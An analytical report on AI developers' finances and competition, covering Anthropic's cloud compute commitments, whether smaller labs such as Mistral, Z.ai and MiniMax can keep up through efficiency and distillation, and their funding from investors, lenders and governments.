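Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, counts at least $121.3 billion that Anthropic owes Google, $110.0 billion it owes Amazon and $44.9 billion it owes Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver, so a late data centre postpones the bill. According to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, while other companies built for it and financed the work based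 on its promise to pay.

Some computing deals are easier to leave. Anthropic agreed in May to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all, but either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). If Anthropic gave notice, it would owe about $3.75 billion more. If SpaceX gave notice, Anthropic would have to replace the capacity quickly, perhaps at a higher price.

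Fixed contracts make size a less reliable advantage, because Anthropic owes the same amount for capacity even if customers leave. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts these obligations with customers' freedom to leave at any time. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, almost 80% more than four times its third-quarter compute bill. To bring compute back to 48% of revenue, as in its one profitable quarter, it would need about $147 billion of sales in those twelve months.

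Growth slowed from almost 150% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third, just as these bills were rising. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, writes that growth may continue and easily cover the commitments, or demand for Claude Code and the other products may be close to saturation, in which case the company could struggle to pay. Mowshowitz mentioned claims of a seasonal dip and expected growth to recover. October's 14% rise in run-rate revenue supports his expectation, though it is only one month.

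A rough calculation shows how much protection Anthropic's cash provides. Suppose that:

- sales stay at $81 billion a year;
- Anthropic pays only its committed amounts for compute, spread evenly between October 2027 and the end of 2030;
- other costs stay at about $23 billion a year, their third-quarter rate without the charge for matching employees' donations.

Anthropic would lose about $13 billion in the first year and $59 billion a year afterwards. The $131 billion it had before its stock-market listing and the $81.3 billion it raised in the listing would last until roughly the end of 2030, when about $449 billion of its commitments would still be due. The cash would last longer than that because some of the other costs are share awards, which don't use cash. If sales instead fell by a third and stayed there, the money would run out in about three years.

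Size therefore gives Anthropic time to recover from one or more bad years, but it also commits the company to bills that only much higher sales can cover. If sales fell short, Anthropic would have idle chips it had already paid for, and it would probably cut prices to fill them, since serving another customer would cost it almost nothing. Smaller developers would lose revenue at once, but any fall in chip rents would help them only as they signed new contracts.

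## Whether a smaller developer can stay close for less money

Mistral can probably pay for between a twentieth and a fifteenth of the research computing that Anthropic or OpenAI buys. It could still stay near the frontier if followers need far less computing than leaders to reach the same ability. Followers do need less, and the amount they need falls every year. But the leaders can use most of the same savings, and once an ability is cheap to reproduce, customers can usually buy it cheaply too.

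### How quickly a given ability becomes cheaper to train

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how much less computing it takes each year to train a model of a given ability. They put 179 models on a single scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They then described a model's place on that scale as:

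ability = k × ln(training operations) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from more computing, and b is the quality of its methods and data. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained several sizes in the same way within each generation. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the number of operations needed to reach a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

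If a model's final training run costs $1 billion today, then at the sixfold yearly rate a developer using newer methods could match it for about $167 million in one year and about $28 million in two. If chips also delivered 49% more computing per dollar and rental prices fell accordingly, the one-year figure would drop to $112 million.

These numbers are rough. Estimates based on individual Llama generations range from no yearly reduction to a fiftyfold one, so matching the $1 billion model after a year could cost anywhere from $20 million to $1 billion. Ho and colleagues trust the largest reductions least because they can't explain why k was so low for the newest Llama generation.

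The estimate also leaves out most of the follower's costs. Final runs took about 10% to 23% of research compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, so a developer with a $167 million final run would normally spend a total of $0.7 billion to $1.7 billion on research compute, plus salaries. A follower can spend less only if it learns the methods from somebody else. But Ho and colleagues excluded models trained on the outputs of stronger ones, so a follower willing to train that way might manage with a smaller run.

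A developer that always knew the newest methods but used the same number of operations every year would still fall behind the frontier by about 0.25 units of ability a year, or five and a half months of frontier progress. Frontier models gained about 0.55 units a year, and improved methods account for roughly 0.3 of that.

### Cheaper designs, published methods and borrowed models

Mistral Large 4 uses a mixture-of-experts design, which needs much less computation than an ordinary network of the same size. An ordinary network uses every parameter to process every token (a word or piece of a word). A mixture-of-experts network splits much of itself into many parts, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports that Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters and passes each token through 4 of 128 experts plus a shared one. Only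 49 billion parameters, less than 5%, are used for a given token, both in training and when the model is run. The chips must still hold all the parameters in memory, so a customer who wants to run the model needs a lot of hardware.

Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. The run took about two months, according to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026), which makes roughly 5.5 million chip-hours. Even at $4 an hour, twice the price assumed earlier for the older H100, that comes to $22 million. Mistral then spent about three more weeks on reinforcement learning before releasing the weights, and the research behind the model probably cost several times as much as the run. Still, Mistral has just raised €3 billion, enough to pay for a run of that size many times over.

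A larger developer can use the same design. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, credits small laboratories such as DeepSeek with clever methods and suggests that a shortage of chips pushes them to take risks on ideas that save computing power. But developers need chips to test whether an idea still works at scale, and some inventions, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, help most in the largest training runs. Google researchers invented the transformer, and OpenAI built the first reasoning model. The big companies also pay more, with junior research scientists earning around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

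Copying a known method costs less than finding it. A small academic team that knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, came fairly close to matching it within seven months. Their model, RoseTTAFold, scored 80.3% on one accuracy measure, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and used about half the computing. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 used 4×10^24 operations and o1 ten times as many, although the o1 figure is little more than a guess.

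A developer can also avoid the work and cost of pretraining by downloading the parameters of a model that someone else has released and training it further on its own data. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, counts more than 100,000 models derived from Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family. This approach may be enough for a firm that needs a good model for one industry. For Mistral or Z.ai, it means giving up control of the base model and relying on other companies to keep releasing theirs, which they may not do. Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024, and Meta, once the main Western supporter of open weights, has backed away from them. Some released models also require a paid licence, as Mistral's Large 4 does for any company that wants to offer it as a service.

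### Distillation

A smaller developer saves the most computing by learning from a rival's finished model. In what most developers now call distillation, a company sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. (Originally, the term meant only training the smaller model on the stronger one's full list of probabilities for each next token.) Training on the answers gives the company some of the benefit of experiments that the strong model's developer has already paid for.

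DeepSeek trained Qwen models of several sizes on R1's outputs, and these distilled models show roughly how much of R1's performance a smaller model can keep. AIME is a mathematics competition for American school students, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. Model sizes are in active parameters.

| Model | Size | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the source | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
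| Distilled Qwen, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, medium | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, small | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest copies stay within about ten points of R1, and the losses grow quickly as the models shrink. The reduction in pretraining compute was several-fold on GPQA and more than a hundredfold on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, so the method shouldn't be judged by any single benchmark. OpenAI's "mini" models, which are probably several times smaller than the models they come from, do better on a broad comparison. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models are weaker at recalling facts.

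Distillation data is cheap. The R1 distillation used about 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, and Denain and Wu cite its count of more than 13 million exchanges for MiniMax alone. At 10,000 tokens each, those exchanges would total about 130 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, they would have cost MiniMax about $2 million, a little over 1% of a year's spending on research compute.

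Distillation is limited by the quality of the resulting model, not by the expense of distilling. A distilled model can do well on the tests its developer had in mind but poorly on other tasks. Reasoning well across many kinds of task usually also takes large-scale reinforcement learning, which the smaller developer has to pay for itself. And imitation alone can't make a model better than the one it copies.

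### Epoch AI's case that spillovers do not make up for ten times less computing

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI argues that efficiency gains narrow such a gap only if they help the smaller developer more than the larger one. If both halve the computing they need, the ratio between them stays the same.

Better algorithms don't favour followers, since the leaders invent at least as many. Knowledge that leaks out of the leading companies favours followers only partly, because leaders also read their rivals' papers and hire their staff. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and by then the leaders would have moved on. One economic estimate of spillovers is that a 10% rise in research by similar firms adds 2% to 3% to a company's market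 value, which seems too little to replace nine tenths of its chips. MiniMax and Z.ai still use most of their research compute outside final training runs, which suggests that copying has not let them skip the experiments. Distillation is the only saving that clearly favours followers, and Ho guesses that it narrows the gap several-fold, but less than tenfold.

The investment bank UBS estimates that leading Chinese models may cost about a tenth as much to train as comparable foreign ones, according to TechNode's *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (2026). If that is right, a tenfold saving on training already exists, but the estimate doesn't cover the larger sum that developers spend on experiments.

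Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's capabilities index in January 2026, just below the 150.0 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached in August 2025. Epoch estimates that K2.5 took 5.8×10^24 operations to train and, more speculatively, that GPT-5 took 6.6×10^25, about eleven times as many. If better methods cut the compute needed sixfold each year, less than six months of progress would explain only a 2.3-fold reduction. Distillation may account for some of the rest, but the GPT-5 estimate may also be too high.

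Another reply is that the cost of catching up falls much faster than the frontier average implies. The LessWrong post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates that the cost of matching a level of ability already reached may fall by as much as sixtyfold a year. In the discussion, the estimate falls to between 16-fold and 26-fold for some levels of ability. The discussion also includes a concession that estimates based on benchmark scores overstate the rate, since followers can aim at those scores directly.

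Ho's essay is also about competing at the very front, and a smaller developer may be content with less. The formula from Ho and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how far behind it would be. With the same methods and a tenth of the operations, a model loses k × ln(10), or about 0.39 units of ability. The frontier moves 0.55 units a year, so the smaller model is about eight months behind. If the developer also learns each new method half a year late, the lag grows to nearly a year. With a fifteenth to a twentieth of the operations, the difference in computing alone would put it ten or eleven months behind. Such a company could therefore stay within about a year of the frontier even if, as Epoch AI concludes, it cannot lead.

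### How far behind the followers are

Most published measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. They are also a fair guide to Chinese developers, since the strongest open-weight models come from China. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several of the comparisons below. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports another by the UK's AI Security Institute, and yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models.

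| Date | What the test covers | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability | about 3 months | Epoch AI |
| January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | General ability, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| August 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | AI Security Institute, in Semafor |
| September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
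| October 2026 | Cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The later rows show longer lags but cover different skills, so they are weak evidence that the gap has widened. A lag in months can also understate how far behind the follower is. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, 3.4 months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached that score, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

Public tests also make followers look closer to the frontier than they are, because a developer can train for questions it has seen. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Open models also fell further behind on Artificial Analysis's new index, released on 27 October 2026, in which about 60% of the tests are private or have secret answers. According to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25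 points* (2026), twelve models with published or promised weights lost 12 to 16 points when the index changed, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. The gap between the best closed model and the best downloadable one grew from 12 points to 26.

Mistral is further behind the frontier than the leading Chinese developers. *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that the preview of Large 4 scored 38 on the old index, behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. The preview tied with GPT-6 Luna, from OpenAI's cheapest line of models, and ranked 64th of 225. It scored 25 on the new index. The finished model scores 26, which ranks tenth of the 23 models in Maier's comparison.

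Large 4 does better at programming. In a blind comparison that Mistral ran with the data company Surge AI, professional annotators rated the preview's code 3.74 out of 5, ahead of GLM-5.3 at 3.60 and behind Claude Opus 5 at 4.22. Its best cybersecurity result was 82% on a test that involves reproducing a real software flaw, though it compares well there partly because closed models that refuse the task score near zero. None of these tests measures Mistral's lag in months. Large 4 ranks behind models that themselves trail the frontier by four to ten months, so a lag of about a year is a reasonable guess, and Mensch's "a few months" looks optimistic.

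### A cheap copy sells at a collapsed price

The price of a given level of performance falls even faster than the cost of training. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell 47% a quarter, or about thirteenfold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 needed about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA's hardest set. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

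The table below shows how the two rates work out for the $1 billion model. The last column starts from work that costs a customer $100 when the model comes out.

| Time after the leader's release | Final run needed to match it | Price of the same work |
|---|---|---|
| At release | $1 billion | $100 |
| One year | $167 million | $7.70 |
| Two years | $28 million | $0.59 |

If the leader sells $2 billion of work in its first year, the same amount of work sells for only $154 million a year later, less than the cost of the copy's final training run. At a 50% serving margin, the copier would have to sell more than twice as much work as the leader just to recover the cost of that run, and ten to twenty times as much to recover the cost of normal research compute.

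Roodman and Bye find that the price of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies briefly charge a premium before competition removes it. A developer that reaches the same score six months late therefore misses the most profitable part of the model's life.

The calculation is too gloomy in some respects. Customers do not all buy the cheapest model that passes a test. One reader of the study objected that real work also includes retries, checks and a person who approves the result, and that the cost of these falls much more slowly. Another pointed out that investors' money subsidises the prices. Lower prices also attract more use. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. UBS estimates that Chinese developers earn gross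 margins of 20% to 40% on metered access while charging 10% to 20% of foreign prices. At those margins, they sell above cost but need $2.50 to $5 of sales to fund each dollar of research.

The leaders can also undercut their own old models. Both GPQA results above come from OpenAI models, and Tabarrok (2026) concludes in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that this makes the threat from open models smaller than it looks. The threat was still large enough to force a response in August 2026, when customers were moving to cheaper Chinese models. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5 (Ars Technica, *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground*, 2026).

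Followers also undercut one another. Fortune (2026) reports that a Chinese developer's shares fell 40% in two days when Moonshot launched Kimi K3. The developer is apparently Z.ai, judging by its revenue of $106 million. *Part II*, a newsletter essay on the business of Chinese language models, attributes thin margins to competitors cutting prices towards zero and to large platforms bundling and subsidising their models.

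### Losing access to models and chips

Distillation can keep a smaller developer close only while the leaders sell access to their best models. If a leader kept its strongest model for itself or for chosen customers, distillers would have to train on the outputs of an older one. The leader would lose sales, so a company with bills as large as Anthropic's has reason to withhold a model only briefly. Even so, withholding a model for six months could put a distiller up to six months further behind.

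Chinese developers also depend on American chips from Nvidia, though they are exploring domestic alternatives, according to Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings*. Many used Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without having to import them. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

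Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). If it now releases a model every six months, a yearly schedule would raise the average age of its newest model from three months to six. Its lag would therefore grow by about three months on average, and by six just before a release.

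Domestic chips could replace only part of the loss for now. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, says it trained its 1.6-trillion-parameter LongCat-2.0 entirely on Chinese processors. Fortune reported in July 2026 that the model matched the models OpenAI and Anthropic had released in February.

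The rule doesn't target Mistral or Cohere, and Mistral owns the European data centres where it trained Large 4. Slower Chinese releases could help Mistral, whose closest open-weight rivals are Chinese, but would hurt smaller companies that build on Chinese weights.

### When AI does the research

A small laboratory with gifted researchers can sometimes produce ideas as good as a large one's. That would be harder if AI agents did most of the research, because the amount of work they do depends on how much computing a company can buy. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent costs $10 an hour to run and that each developer spends a tenth of its research compute on agents. With a research compute budget of $1.5 billion, Mistral would get 15 million agent hours a year, equivalent to 7,500 full-time workers. That is several times its present staff, but about a seventeenth of the 125,000 that OpenAI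 would get with $25 billion.

The leaders could also use models they have not released. If agents produce more ideas than anyone has the chips to test, how fast a company progresses will depend on how many experiments it can run. Ho expects this to widen the gap in ability even if the gap in computing stays fixed, though in April 2026 he called the gains so far noticeable rather than game-changing. In October, Epoch AI said that AI could not yet automate AI research. A month later it gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

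Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. Smaller developers can rent some of that capacity at falling prices. But they have access only to the leaders' public models, and how much they lose as a result depends on how much better the leaders' private models are.

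## Investors, lenders, parent companies and governments as sources of money

Z.ai and MiniMax spend far more on building models than they earn from customers, and Mistral probably does too. Cheaper methods lower their costs, but someone else still has to pay the difference. How long that can continue depends partly on who pays, because a venture fund, a bank and a government have different goals and stop paying for different reasons.

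| Source of money | What the developer gives up | What the provider wants | What tends to end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture fund | Shares | To sell the shares for several times their price, usually within about ten years | No buyer in sight at a higher price |
| Strategic shareholder (a company in a related business) | Shares, often alongside a commercial deal | Orders, technology or influence over a supplier | A change in the shareholder's own plans |
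| Bank lending against chips | Interest and a claim on the equipment | Repayment on schedule | Falling chip prices or rents |
| Stock-market investors | Shares and published accounts | A rising share price | A low share price, which makes new shares expensive to issue |
| Parent company | Independence | Better products or prestige | Falling profits in the main business |
| Government | Promises about data, jobs or location | A domestic supplier | A budget cut or an election |

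A company never has to repay money it raises by selling new shares, but its existing owners are left with a smaller part of the company. The part sold equals the new money divided by the company's value after the round. When Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of a little over €21 billion, it sold about 14% of itself. At half that valuation, it would have had to sell about 29% to raise the same amount. A founder who started with 50% and kept every share through five rounds, each selling 14% of the company, would end up with about 23%.

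### Mistral's rounds and its loan

Mistral had raised $2.9 billion from share sales by March 2026, according to a figure from the data company Dealroom cited by Claw Times. ASML led the last of these funding rounds, and Data Phoenix puts Mistral's valuation that spring at €11.7 billion.

Mistral borrowed money for the first time on 30 March 2026, taking a loan of $830 million (The Next Web, *Mistral secures $830M from seven banks*, 2026). Laurent's *Mistral réunit 722 millions d'euros pour financer l'achat de 13 800 GPU* (2026) gives the amount as €722 million. The loan pays for 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, or about $60,000 a chip. Quartz puts the site's capacity at 44 megawatts.

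Linklaters, the law firm that advised the banks, describes the loan as Europe's first limited-recourse financing of AI chips. The banks rely mainly on the project's equipment and income for repayment and have only a limited claim on Mistral's other assets, so those assets are fairly safe if the data centre fails. But chips are poor security because they lose value so fast.

The loan's terms are private, but as an illustration, suppose that Mistral repays the $830 million in equal yearly instalments over five years at 8% interest. It would pay $208 million a year and still owe $371 million after three years. If the chips were worth $830 million at the start and kept 72% of their value each year, the rate that Cottier and colleagues assumed, they would be worth about $310 million after three years. The banks could not recover everything they were owed by selling the chips, so they need to believe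 that somebody will keep paying to use them.

Two large customers help Mistral pay for computing capacity. Gide, the law firm that advised Mistral, says part of the capacity will go to Nvidia. In July 2026, Microsoft agreed to use some of the capacity Mistral is building in Europe, in a deal worth several billion dollars, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026).

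The €3 billion round followed on 8 September. Samsung Electronics led it. The co-leads were PSG Equity, an investment firm that was already a shareholder, and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the Swedish firm EQT manages. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls the round the largest sale of shares ever completed by a European technology company. The company says it will use the money for research on frontier models, more computing capacity for training, infrastructure, and commercial growth in more countries, but does not say how much will go to each. The earlier estimate that Mistral could spend $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion a year on research assumed that all the money raised would go to research compute, so the true figure is probably lower.

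The €3 billion round, the largest in the history of European technology, was worth about $3.49 billion on the day of the announcement, according to Deutscher. It would have covered about 35%, or 32 days, of Anthropic's $9.9 billion compute bill for July to September 2026.

Together, the equity and the loan come to about $7.2 billion, nearly three quarters of the roughly $10 billion that Anthropic had spent beyond what its customers paid it. Mistral has therefore not been short of money by the standards of Anthropic's early years, but it is raising money at a time when the leading developers spend far more.

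Many of Mistral's backers also do business with it. Nvidia sells it chips, owns shares in it and will use its data centre. HSBC is a customer and a lender, BNP Paribas is a lender and a shareholder, and ASML is a customer and a shareholder. Investment from a customer can be a good sign, because a customer knows the product better than a venture fund does. But Nvidia gets some of its investment back as chip sales, so its investment is weaker evidence that Mistral will be profitable than the same sum from a pension fund would be.

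### Z.ai and MiniMax on the stock market

The two Chinese developers sold shares to the public instead. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 at HK$116.20 a share and raised HK$4.3 billion (about $550 million), according to 财经网's *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元* (2026). Caixin (2025) reported that Z.ai had set aside about 70% of the proceeds for model research between 2026 and 2028. MiniMax listed a day later and raised around $620 million, according to The Decoder's *Minimax stock doubles on Hong Kong debut*. Its shares roughly doubled that day, so MiniMax might have been able to sell the same shares for twice as much.

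Neither company was making a profit or expected to make one soon. Z.ai lost 4.7 billion yuan in 2025, about six and a half times its revenue. MiniMax lost $1.87 billion, but CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026) attributes most of that to an accounting charge like Anthropic's. Without such charges, it lost $251 million, about three times its revenue. In July, Jiang's *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (2026) still described Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, as putting artificial general intelligence ahead of quick profits.

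Investors bought anyway, and the share prices then moved violently.

| Date in 2026 | Z.ai share price | MiniMax share price |
|---|---|---|
| Listing, 8 and 9 January | HK$116.20 | HK$165 |
| 29 May | HK$1,993 (day's high) | about HK$841 |
| 12 June | HK$1,097 | HK$396 |
| 23 June, morning | HK$2,052 | – |
| Sale of new shares, 13 and 14 July | HK$1,588 | HK$268 |
| 17 July | HK$1,107 | HK$216 |
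| 20 October | below HK$500 | – |

第一财经's *智谱市值跌破万亿港元* (2026) reports that Z.ai's market value passed HK$1 trillion (about $128 billion) on 22 June and fell back the next day. That value was about 1,300 times the company's 2025 revenue, and Dina (2026) asked in *Zhipu share sale* whether Z.ai could justify such a price.

Z.ai used its high share price to raise more money in July, selling 19.78 million new shares to a small group of professional investors for HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion). Baker McKenzie (2026) says this was the first time a listed company that mainly develops language models had sold additional shares. Z.ai sold them at 13% below the market price, and The Standard (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that investors wanted more shares than were available. The sale raised seven times as much as the listing, with about half as many shares. At HK$500 a share, it would have raised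 less than HK$10 billion.

MiniMax raised HK$16 billion in the same week, according to Davis Polk's *MiniMax concurrent HK$16.04 billion placement of shares and convertible bonds*. New shares brought in HK$9.5 billion. The other HK$6.5 billion came from convertible bonds, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. These bonds pay no interest, fall due in 2027 and can be exchanged at HK$335 a share. If the market price is not above that, the lenders will want their money back instead.

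Both companies sold their shares just before prices fell. On 17 July, Z.ai's shares fell 28% and MiniMax's 16% after news about their rival Moonshot, according to TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026). Within four days of the two sales, Z.ai's new shareholders had lost 30% and MiniMax's had lost 19%. By 20 October, Z.ai's price had dropped below HK$500, according to 东方财富网's *港股大模型股持续走低，智谱跌6%，MINIMAX跌7%* (2026). That was less than a third of what the July buyers had paid, though still four times the listing price.

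### How long MiniMax's money lasts

MiniMax publishes enough to work out its runway. According to MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), it had $1,323 million in cash and similar assets at the end of June. The July fundraising added about $2,035 million after costs, at 7.8 Hong Kong dollars to the US dollar, which makes $3,358 million. Its adjusted loss for the half-year was $293 million, or $586 million a year. If losses stay at that level:

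runway = $3,358 million ÷ $586 million a year = 5.7 years

If MiniMax has to repay the convertible bonds in cash, it loses $833 million and the runway shortens to 4.3 years.

Even that is optimistic, because MiniMax is spending cash faster than it records losses. In the first half of 2026 it raised about $620 million from the listing and borrowed another $98 million from banks, but its cash rose by only $272 million, so it used roughly $450 million. Much of the difference between the cash it used and its losses went on equipment and advance payments, which accountants do not count as losses straight away.

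The more important question is what happens if research spending grows. MiniMax spent about $426 million on research and development in the twelve months to June 2026, and spending in the first half of the year was 2.4 times what it had been a year earlier. Suppose that it now triples each year, a little slower than Epoch AI's estimate of the growth in training costs. The rest of the business roughly broke even in the first half of 2026, so research spending is a fair stand-in for the whole loss:

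- In the year to June 2027, research costs $1,277 million, which leaves $2,081 million.
- In the following year it costs $3,830 million, or $319 million a month, so the remaining money lasts six and a half months.

| Case | Runway from July 2026 if bondholders take shares | If MiniMax repays the bonds in cash |
|---|---|---|
| Losses stay at the level of early 2026 | 69 months | 52 months |
| Cash use stays at the level of early 2026 | 45 months | 34 months |
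| Research spending triples each year | 18 months | 16 months |

Growing sales would not help MiniMax much. If its revenue kept growing 3.8-fold a year, as it did in the first half, but it still kept only 18% of revenue after direct costs, the extra gross profit would pay for about one more month in the tripling case.

Without the $2 billion it raised in July, MiniMax's cash would have lasted 27 months at constant losses and about 12 months with research spending tripling. The new money adds three and a half years if losses stay constant, but only about six months if MiniMax tries to match the growth in training costs. A developer that tries to match that growth must return to investors about once a year and raise several times as much each time.

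Z.ai is in a similar position but is better funded. It lost 2.07 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 (*Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*, 2026), and the July sale raised 27.2 billion yuan, enough to cover more than six years of losses at that rate. It also planned to list in Shanghai and raise another 15 billion yuan, including 12 billion for its general-purpose models.

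### Parent companies

A parent company can pay for a laboratory with profits from its other businesses, as Google and Meta do, without selling shares or publishing the laboratory's accounts.

Among smaller developers, DeepSeek is the main example of one funded by its parent company, a hedge fund. A hedge fund might manage $10 billion, charge a yearly fee of 2% and keep a fifth of its profits. If it earned 20% in a good year, it would take in $600 million before paying its staff. That could easily cover the $25 million to $58 million that research on DeepSeek-V3 may have cost, but not $1 billion a year for a frontier model. In a year with no profits, the fund would take in only $200 million.

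A rich technology company could take over a developer that runs out of money. Alibaba already owns part of MiniMax, but it develops its own Qwen models and may see little reason to pay for a second family of models. A deal like Microsoft's with Inflection returns some money to investors, but customers lose an independent supplier.

### Governments

Governments pay developers mainly by buying shares, lending money or placing orders. Mistral is the clearest example of the first two. The Grand Duchy of Luxembourg bought shares in the September round, and the French public investment bank Bpifrance, already a shareholder, bought more. The Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Union backs, was investing in Mistral for the first time (Colliander, 2026, *Miljardregn över europeiska AI-jätten när svenska EQT kliver in*). Bpifrance and La Banque Postale, which the French state controls, were among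 the seven banks that made the loan.

Mistral did not publish how much each investor and lender provided. It raised €3 billion in the round and borrowed $830 million, and private investors and commercial banks supplied much of both. Even if governments had provided half of the total, their share would be about $2.2 billion, or three weeks of Anthropic's compute bill.

The European Union's largest AI spending plan would help developers indirectly. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a target of €20 billion in public and private money for "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. The target doesn't show how much governments will pay. The full €20 billion equals about seven months of Anthropic's compute bill at the September exchange rate, and it would be spread over several sites and years. Mistral could use such a centre at a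 subsidised price, but so could universities and Mistral's European competitors.

Orders from national governments help Mistral more directly, because they count as revenue and may last for years, but they are limited by the company's size. If governments provided half of Mistral's target of $960 million a year, a 50% serving margin on that $480 million would leave $240 million for salaries and research, well short of the $0.6 billion to $1.4 billion that a new model requires.

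Chinese authorities have helped mainly by making it easier to raise private money. In June 2026, the Shanghai stock exchange clarified how AI companies can list before they have much revenue (Shen, 2026, *Shanghai clarifies IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US*). This costs the government almost nothing, but it works only while investors want the shares.

Public support of this size can keep a developer in business, and it may persuade private investors that the state will not let the company fail. It is not yet enough to fund a frontier research budget anywhere in Europe.

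### Whether investors will keep paying

Investors may keep funding AI developers with small revenue as a sensible bet on a small chance of owning part of a very large market. Or they may be buying because prices are rising and others are buying, in which case the money will stop when investors' mood changes, whatever the developers have achieved.

A rough calculation shows what the sensible bet requires. Suppose investors want 20% a year for five years, think the company has a one-in-five chance of success, expect to lose everything otherwise, and expect a successful company to be worth ten times its revenue. Then:

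revenue needed in five years = valuation today × 1.2⁵ ÷ (0.2 × 10) ≈ 1.24 × valuation today

| Company and date in 2026 | Valuation | Revenue needed in five years | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, September | $24 billion | $30 billion | 2.0 times |
| MiniMax, July share sale | $12 billion | $15 billion | 2.3 times |
| Z.ai, October, at HK$500 | $30 billion | $37 billion | 2.7 times |
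| Z.ai, June peak | $128 billion | $159 billion | 3.5 times |

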